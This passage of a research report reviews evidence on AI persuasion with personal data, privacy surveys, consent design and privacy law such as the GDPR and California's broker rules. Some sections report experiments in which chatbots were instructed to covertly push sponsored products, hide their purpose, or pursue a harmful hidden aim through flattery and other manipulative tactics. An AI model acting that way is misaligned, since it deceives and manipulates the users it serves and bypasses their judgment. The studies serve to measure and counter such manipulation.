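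Four in ten users in the hidden group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Those who did encounter the arguments still changed their opinions much less than people who had the open conversation, presumably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The experiment did not compare a chatbot that knew users' opinions with one that didn't, so it does not measure how much the data added to the chatbot's influence. It shows that hiding the persuasion made it much less effective, at least when the only tool was an instruction to the chatbot.

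### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Personal data | Compared with | Outcome | Gain from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Personality guessed from "likes" | Advertisement for the opposite personality | Purchases | About 50%, without random delivery |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024 | Demographics and politics | General message by the same model | Opinion | None found |
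| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes also demographics | Same kinds of model without the data | Opinion | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues, 2026 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | General appeal | Donations and ratings | Found in one experiment of two |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot without the data or the instruction to use it | Opinion | 0.57 points on a 7-point scale |

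The kind of data used is one likely reason for the differences. It is hard to tell from someone's age and Conservative vote which argument on data privacy would convince them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes the view that models need richer characteristics, such as personality or moral values. In four studies with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to match messages to such traits and found that these influenced people more than general messages. However, some of their results show only how persuasive people found a message, not whether it changed their minds.

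*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that even detailed profiles help less with persuasion than one might expect. The researchers recorded 1,035 people's conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot, and asked GPT-4o and three other models to predict how far each person's belief would shift. Adding a profile of the person's personality, moral values and life goals clearly improved only one model's predictions. If the profiles had revealed much about who was easy to persuade, they would probably have helped more of the models.

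Personal data also adds less when a model's general arguments are already good. In a dialogue, even a chatbot that starts without a profile can use what the person reveals. If a user says that she opposes a policy because of its cost, the chatbot can answer that objection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and some of that advantage may come from adapting to what people say. Experiments that compare chatbots with and without a profile therefore measure only part of personal data's value to a persuader, the value of having it in advance.

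Finally, most researchers measure opinions, and their results may not carry over to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to a model. In the second of two experiments, persuasion raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and providing information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. This experiment did not test personal data, so a profile might still help more to get people to act than to change what they think. An organiser may gain more by finding people who already agree and asking them to act.

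### What 0.43 points means for ten million people

Suppose ten million people each discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot that has their personal data. Suppose also that, near the middle of the scale from 0 to 100, one person in a hundred stands at each point. An extra shift of 0.43 points then moves 0.43% of them from just below the middle to just above it:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.43 = 43,000

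In the British experiments, a chatbot given a basic instruction to persuade moved people by 8.34 points. On the same assumptions, the chatbot would win over 834,000 people without personal data and 877,000 with it, so the data would account for about one in twenty of the people won over.

Forty-three thousand votes can decide a close election, but few people will spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine unless they are paid. If 5% of the ten million did so, using personal data would win over 2,150 people. About 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the gain from the data faded at the same rate, 860 people would still be persuaded. An opponent using the same method could cancel out some of that gain.

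As with the fall in Google searches, the average may reflect a large effect on a few people. If one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and the rest did not move, that would be much more worrying for autonomy than a tiny shift in everyone, particularly if those few were lonely, ill or in debt.

### Testing for manipulation

None of these averages shows whether the influence was manipulative, because honest and manipulative messages could change a person's mind by the same amount. A chatbot could use data showing that Ines worries about cost to give her accurate figures, which she can weigh in her decision. It could also use data showing that she fears illness to exaggerate a danger, which would distort her judgment.

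A test would have to measure at least whether people noticed the influence, whether they understood its purpose, and whether they still endorsed the result after learning both. It would also have to check whether the claims they heard were true, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. False claims may deceive even someone who reasons carefully, without any use of her personal data.

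Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close to testing whether personal data makes people easier to influence. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one. Among people who used a chatbot instructed to promote these books, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and even fewer people noticed.

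Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. After choosing, they learned which books were sponsored and could choose again. Among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only 30% to 39% had initially kept it, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

Most of the keepers therefore stood by their choice, which suggests that the chatbot had not simply overridden their preferences. But they may have stood by it because the chatbot was still influencing them. It had praised the sponsored books and added warnings to its descriptions of others, and learning which books were sponsored did not give anyone a fair description of the alternatives. A change of mind does not prove that the chatbot had bypassed someone's reasons either, because a person may give up a book she would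 have enjoyed just because she is annoyed at the trick.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling people about the influence while it was happening. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as getting users to trust companies with their data. About half of them saw an on-screen explanation of the chatbot's aim and its manipulative tactics, such as flattery. These people moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

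This is good evidence that much of the influence depended on people not understanding it. A plain "Sponsored" label in the book experiment made no significant difference, perhaps because it identified the product without explaining what the chatbot was doing. However, Smith and colleagues did not test their warnings on an honest chatbot, so the warnings may have led some participants to reject even good advice. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, both groups rated the advice lower. They did not ask about the original belief again, so nobody knows whether the 15 points disappeared.

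Neither experiment varied how much the chatbot knew about people, and the sponsored books were chosen at random, not matched to anyone's weaknesses. To link manipulation to personal data, researchers would need to give a persuasive chatbot real profiles of half its users. Afterwards, they would need to tell everyone what the chatbot had done, correct any false claims, and measure opinions again. If the disclosure and corrections undid more of the influence among people whose profiles the chatbot had used, the data had probably helped it bypass their reasoning. Otherwise, the data had more likely helped it find reasons that mattered to them. The experiment would need a very large sample if the effect of personal data is as small as it was in Britain, where researchers needed nearly 77,000 participants to measure a gain of 0.43 points.

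## Surveys, consent studies and the effect of privacy laws

Surveys are the main evidence of how much control people think they have over their data, because most people whose data companies trade will never take part in an experiment or a lawsuit. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) reports that 73% of American adults felt they had little or no control over what companies do with their data, and 79% felt the same about the government. Both shares had fallen a little since 2019, while the share who said they understood little or nothing of what companies were doing with their data rose from 59% to 67%. In Pew's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), 71% expected greater use of AI to have that effect.

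Europeans seem less pessimistic than Americans about control over their data. In Eurobarometer's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025), an EU opinion survey, 48% of respondents said the right to control one's own data was applied well in their country, and 41% said it was not. The contrast with the United States may not be due to the GDPR, because the survey questions differed. A European could think her country applies the right well and still feel that she has little control herself. The share answering "well" also ranged from 30% in Greece to 65% in Malta, although both countries have the same GDPR.

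In the 2026 edition, 51% of Europeans thought their digital rights in general were well protected, up from 44% a year earlier (HTN, *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*, 2026). Yet 47% felt personally affected by the misuse of personal data (European Commission, 2026).

These surveys measure whether people feel in control of their data, which can differ from whether they are. Californians who opted out of GM's data sales presumably felt in control, although GM went on selling their data to two brokers. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how much control people have lost, but they are more useful for studying inhibition, which depends on what people believe.

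### How many people have given up

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They call this digital resignation. They consider it a rational response to surveillance, and they think ordinary corporate practices encourage it.

In *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether people can meaningfully consent to the use of their data. They surveyed 2,014 American adults and gave them a quiz of 17 true-or-false statements. 77% got nine or fewer right. Only 44% knew that a site with a privacy policy may still share their data without permission, and only 38% knew that an online shop may charge people different prices depending on where they are. Some questions, such as one about airline prices on travel sites,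 had little to do with consent, but misunderstanding what a privacy policy promises bears directly on it.

Turow and colleagues counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to believe they had little control. In their survey, 91% agreed with the first statement, 79% with the second and 74% with both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 72% (0.91 × 0.79) would agree with both, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. Someone who agrees with both may still run an ad blocker and refuse cookies.

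The survey included an offer much like Ines's loyalty card, a supermarket discount in return for personal information. 47% said they would accept, and 81% of those people were resigned. Turow and colleagues conclude that people give up their data mainly out of resignation, because only about half of those who accepted thought such exchanges were fair. But most people who did not accept were resigned too. Their figures imply a share of about 68%:

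(0.74 − 0.47 × 0.81) / 0.53 ≈ 0.68

The 13-point gap suggests that resignation makes some people more willing to accept the discount, but resignation can't be the main difference between those who accept it and those who don't.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers call it the privacy paradox when people say they care about privacy but share their data freely. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, an experiment with thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Small things, such as the order in which digital wallets were listed, affected which one the students chose. The researchers also offered one group a free pizza for the email addresses of three friends. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), an overwhelming majority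 took the pizza, and students who had expressed stronger preferences for privacy behaved essentially like the rest.

The pizza experiment tested whether students would give away somebody else's data rather than their own. An email address is also much less sensitive than a diagnosis, and a student could reasonably expect no harm from giving it to researchers at his own university.

Concern about privacy is only weakly related to behaviour. The Benton Institute's *Why We're So Hypocritical About Online Privacy* summarises a meta-analysis of 166 studies with 75,269 participants, which found that people who worried more used fewer online services and disclosed less, except on social media. *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* followed 1,403 Germans over three interviews. People who were more concerned than others shared slightly less, and people also shared slightly less when they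 were more concerned than usual, but their concern had no effect on what they shared six months later.

The evidence on social media is less settled. When Masur and Ranzini repeated three influential studies in 2025, they found that people with more privacy concerns also disclosed more, possibly because people who post a lot have more to worry about. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that more concerned people tended to take more protective measures, while more trusting people tended to disclose more. Worried users may therefore keep posting but restrict who can see their posts, and a researcher who counts only the posts would miss this.

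### What the paradox implies about autonomy

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Solove distinguishes two common interpretations. According to the first, people's behaviour reveals what they really want and shows that they place a low value on privacy. If so, Ines's use of her card shows that she prefers the discount, her autonomy is intact, and a law that stopped the exchange would override her choice.

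The second explanation is that biases and manipulative design distort behaviour, so it is a poor guide to what people want. *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023) takes a similar view and adds that people cannot know the risks they are accepting, particularly when AI will draw inferences from the data. The harm here would be to the way Ines decides. Honest design might repair some of it, but she still could not know what a model will infer next year.

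Solove rejects both. He argues that the studies examine decisions about particular data in particular situations, whereas surveys measure how much people value privacy in general. Someone who values privacy highly can still tell a shop her postcode because she expects no harm from it. Her decision does not contradict her values, nor does it show that she would also sell her medical history.

Resignation is another possible explanation. A resigned shopper may understand the exchange and still hand over the card because she thinks the supermarket, or somebody else, will get the data anyway. Like the residents of Austin's food desert, she reasons soundly but has only poor options, so teaching her more about data collection would not help her.

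All four explanations could be true of different people, or of Ines on different days. One way to tell them apart is to change how easy it is to refuse tracking and whether refusing works. We would expect people who don't mind tracking to accept it even when refusing is just as easy, and resigned people to refuse once refusing works.

### Guessing what a model will infer

To consent to inferences from their data, people need some idea of what a company can infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts and asked which of eight attributes, such as age or occupation, a language model could work out from each. Every text gave away one attribute. Participants identified it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status and worst on occupation. People who used chatbots every day did no better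 than people who rarely did.

Participants then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer guess the attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time on the same task. One text mentioned a ghost in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but left in references to an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model still guessed Munich. A participant hid the city by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

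Wang and colleagues examined 124 of the rewrites. Most people paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. Being deliberately vague worked better. The texts were invented, so participants may have tried less hard than they would with their own secrets. But they were told what each text gave away, whereas Ines would not know that her question about her medicine gave anything away.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied what people think of the inferences a language model could draw about them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users ran their own chat histories through a tool that showed them these inferences. Each user rated about twelve, half chosen by the user and half chosen by the tool as the most sensitive.

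The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. One woman had not expected the system to infer that she might be socially isolated. About a tenth of the inferences made people uncomfortable and seemed wrong to them, for instance when the tool treated a single request as a lasting habit.

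People's comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot's operator used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target them, and 2.34 when other companies' apps used it to act on the user's behalf. This fits contextual integrity better than the idea that people just want less inference. The study does not show what people would think of an operator that keeps the inference to itself but also uses it to choose advertisements, which is roughly what OpenAI and Meta have announced.

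Eighteen people willing to upload their chats for a study are probably more relaxed about sharing them than most. Still, the two studies together suggest that people are bad at predicting what can be inferred about them but reasonably good at judging inferences once they see them. Showing users what a chatbot has inferred, and letting them correct or restrict it, could therefore give them more control than asking for consent before they type.

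### Whether reading and clicking give control

In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated how long it would take to read privacy policies. A typical policy took about ten minutes, and they estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year:

1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours

Reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take about six working weeks. In Pew's 2023 survey, 56% of Americans said they frequently clicked "agree" without reading. The Brussels Times' *Vast majority of EU internet users protected their data in 2025* reports that 37.6% of EU internet users said they read privacy statements before sharing data. The European figure probably overstates how much people read, since someone who skimmed one policy in a year might honestly answer yes.

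A language model can now summarise a policy in seconds, which saves much of the reading time that McDonald and Cranor calculated. But a summary can't clarify a vague policy. If the policy states that the company shares data with unnamed "partners", Ines can't learn who they are from the summary, and she usually has to accept the terms or leave.

Researchers have randomly varied the design of cookie banners to see how it affects consent. In 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues tested different banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Design had a large effect, and when visitors had to switch on each type of tracking themselves, fewer than one in a thousand allowed all of it. In a smaller experiment with 40 people, published in 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that moving the "reject" button off the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.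 Only 11.8% of the 680 banners they checked on popular British websites complied with even a minimal reading of European law.

If hiding a button changes the answers of a fifth of visitors, those people's clicks are not good evidence of what they want, which counts against the view that behaviour simply reveals preferences. But Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Tesary Lin, who randomised banners across many websites in a 2025 study, found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them. Presumably some of them don't mind tracking and others just want to read the page. Hardly anyone bothers to tick optional boxes, so the tiny share who opted in on the German site doesn't show how many people accept tracking.

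Refusing can also cost money, because some European sites make users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting tracking. Debating Europe's *Cookies, affordability, and online choice in Europe* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 people run in partnership with Google, found that an internet funded by subscriptions would be more accessible to urban users and those with higher incomes. Google profits from advertising and so benefits from this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible. It also casts doubt on the consent these sites collect, because if only people with money can afford to refuse, the consent of those without it is weak evidence of what they would prefer.

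### Solove's objection and a defence of control

Solove thinks people could not manage their own privacy even if every banner were honest and every policy short, because the task is endless and becomes unmanageable as the number of organisations grows. Ines dealt with four organisations in one day. Each may pass her data to others, and The Markup's volunteers found more than 100 buyers in the files of one broker. She would have to decide about each organisation that held her data, and reconsider whenever its terms changed.

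More time to decide would not solve the problem either, because the consequences of one disclosure depend on the others. Letting a supermarket record that she buys antacids is harmless to Ines until someone combines it with her purchases of decaffeinated coffee, and she has to decide about each disclosure without knowing whether that will happen. Solove concludes that new rights to refuse, inspect and delete mostly give people more to do. He wants lawmakers to regulate how organisations store, use and transfer data instead.

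Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2024) defends the control account of privacy, the idea that each person should be able to decide who gets her data and on what conditions. Birnhack accepts that people have little control in practice, especially over companies whose business depends on data, and he reports the critics' charge that privacy as control achieves the opposite of what it promises. But he separates the idea, which he defends, from the mechanisms the law uses to implement it, such as notices and consent forms.

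The distinction weakens Solove's objection. Consent forms fail to give Ines control, but control is still worth pursuing by other means. She might have more of it if the law forbade the supermarket to sell her records unless she asked it to, because she could then refuse by doing nothing. A control theorist can even support outright prohibitions as a form of indirect control. The theorist and Solove would then want much the same laws and disagree mainly about why. They would still disagree over the law itself if Ines wanted to waive a prohibition.

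### What happened after the GDPR

Economists have compared companies and websites before and after the GDPR became enforceable in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology firms, many of which could collect data on visitors. By the end of the year, the number had returned to its earlier level. Sites had been more likely to drop small firms than large ones, so the market also became more concentrated, at least for a time.

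Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a firm that tracked visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the firm observed about 12.5% fewer people, which suggests that a fair number had used their right to refuse tracking. It could follow the remaining visitors for longer, probably because many privacy-minded people used to delete their cookies, which made one person look like several new ones. Once they opted out altogether, the firm's remaining data was more accurate.

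Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European firms that used a large cloud provider with similar American ones, and estimated that two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. This is probably the best evidence that the law reduced the amount of data companies hold. The records do not show how much of the data was personal, or whether the firms deleted location logs, for example, or only old invoices.

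The law had drawbacks as well. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated that it drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Many of the vanished apps had few users, and some may have existed mainly to collect data. But nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so Janßen and colleagues think that users lost some good ones. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that companies exposed to the law lost about 8% of their profits on average. They found that small technology firms suffered most, while the largest, which can spread the cost of lawyers over millions of customers, were hardly affected.

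None of these studies measured autonomy, and it would be hard to infer from their results. In the travel data, for example, people who opted out gained some control, but companies could track those who did not opt out more reliably than before.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier from the app. Industry estimates of the share of users who agreed varied, but most were well below half.

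Many people had used the same apps for years without looking for the setting that limited tracking, but they refused tracking when Apple asked them plainly and the phone enforced their answer. This fits resignation better than the view that people don't care. The wording may have encouraged refusals, since "track" sounds more sinister than "personalise", so they aren't a neutral measure of preference.

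Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after Apple's change. The phone withheld the identifier, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and a few computed their own identifier from other features of the phone. The change made it much harder, but not impossible, to link a person's activity across apps.

Bo Bian and colleagues found that after Apple began requiring apps to ask permission to track users, complaints of financial fraud fell by about 3% more in American postal areas with a 10% higher share of iPhone users. If this happened because less data was circulating, people gained some safety without knowing it. Other economists found that smaller online shops lost revenue because they had relied on Facebook's targeting to find customers. In 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million because it thought the system's design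 placed an unfair burden on smaller publishers. Apple's ability to switch off tracking for hundreds of millions of people also gives a private company a good deal of unchecked power, even when it uses that power well.

### Opt-out signals and deletion requests

People can also refuse tracking on the web with a single setting. It makes the browser send every site a signal, called the Global Privacy Control, that the site must not sell or share the user's data. California and several other states require companies to obey it. In 2025, Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University tested 40 online retailers and found that 12 appeared to ignore the signal. A user would have trouble noticing this, because the page looks the same whether or not the site obeys. From January 2027, a California law will require browsers to offer such a setting, so many more people will send the signal, but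 the law will not by itself make sites comply.

Requests to individual companies often fail too, as they did in Consumer Reports' project. In a study published in 2025, Elina van Kempen and colleagues sent access requests to all 543 data brokers registered in California, and more than 40% never replied. Those that did often asked for more personal data to verify the requester's identity. A cautious person might reasonably hesitate to send a broker her identity documents to find out what data it holds about her.

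California's deletion platform, which lets a resident send one request to all 575 listed brokers, is the most direct attempt to solve Solove's problem of scale. Writing to each broker separately would take nearly 96 hours, assuming a modest ten minutes per request. Brokers had to begin processing the platform's requests in August 2026 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. They face a fine of $200 a day for each request they fail to honour.

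The platform does not cover the supermarket's own records of Ines, and brokers may keep some kinds of information, including many public records. Brokers that fail to register are also hard to find. Deletion does not change the statistical link between purchases and health, so any shop that has her receipts can still estimate her health.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to the EU's data rules. It would narrow the definition of personal data, let people refuse cookies with one click, and stop a site from asking again about the same purpose for six months. Browsers would eventually send people's choices to sites automatically, much as the Global Privacy Control does. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent, by relying on what the GDPR calls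 their legitimate interests.

In early December 2026 the bill was still a proposal and the GDPR applied unchanged, because the member states, which wanted to keep the existing definition, had yet to agree on the text with the European Parliament. The negotiators could keep the provisions that make refusing consent easier and drop those that reduce the effect of refusing, or do the reverse. A one-click refusal would be less useful to Ines if companies needed her consent for fewer uses of her data.

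### Rules that bind the company whatever she chooses

All of these measures except the legitimate-interests rule leave the decision to the individual. One reason to do so is that people want different things. Ines may want her location history for her own use, while her sister wants nobody to have hers, and a right to choose lets both get what they want. Rights of access have also exposed practices that regulators had missed. But the benefits go mostly to people with time and knowledge, and if only 5% of customers use a right, it changes little about how a company treats the rest.

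Lawmakers can instead limit what companies collect. Maryland's general privacy law, in force since October 2025, restricts collection to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer has asked for, and bans the sale of sensitive data even with the customer's consent. Under a rule like this, a speedometer app could measure Ines's speed but would have no legitimate reason to send her coordinates to an advertiser. Data that nobody holds cannot leak, be used in a model or give anyone power over her, so limits on collection are the most natural remedy for domination.

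Since 2018, the GDPR has required companies to limit personal data to what is "necessary", but the word is difficult to interpret, and audits show that companies still collect a great deal. A strict reading might also prevent useful discoveries, since medical researchers often find uses for hospital records that nobody foresaw when the records were made. It would also make it harder for a start-up with no data to compete with a company that has twenty years of it.

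Bans on particular uses avoid some of these problems. California's ban on setting insurance rates from driving data protected drivers when notices and opt-outs had not. Such bans still allow harmless uses of the data, such as finding a stolen car. But a ban covers only the uses that lawmakers thought of, and companies may still hold data that they could use in other ways, as LexisNexis did with Californians' locations. A ban can also hurt people who benefit from the practice. In Dubé and Misra's pricing experiment, most customers did better under personalized pricing than under the most profitable single price.

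A duty of loyalty is more flexible. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose that companies entrusted with people's data should have to act in those people's best interests, somewhat as a doctor or lawyer must. A chatbot operator that secretly steered users towards sponsored books would probably breach this duty, even if legislators had never anticipated the practice. Because methods of manipulation keep changing, this flexibility makes the duty the best fit of the three for dealing with it.

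Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to a related proposal on the grounds that a company that depends on advertising revenue cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A lawyer, by contrast, doesn't earn her living by selling her clients' attention. Companies would not know what a duty of loyalty required until courts decided which conflicts of interest were tolerable. It is also unclear how a data broker could owe loyalty to people who never entrusted it with anything. A limit on collecting or selling data would apply to brokers more easily.

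Someone who values autonomy may object to all three because they take choices away. If Ines would gladly sell her shopping history for $50 a month, a ban on the sale denies her that income for her own protection. The objection is strong when the use of her data affects only her, but weaker when her consent affects other people. If a few hundred customers agree to disclose their illnesses, a company may be able to infer other customers' illnesses from their purchases. In a democracy, Ines also has a say in the rules, and Roberts regards that say as the proper check on power over personal data. In Pew's survey, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies may do with data, and 7% wanted less.

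Individual rights and binding rules also depend on each other. To enforce a ban on using grocery data in insurance, a regulator would first have to find out that an insurer had bought some. The Acxiom files listed insurers among the buyers only because some state laws let people ask who had received their data, and some people did.
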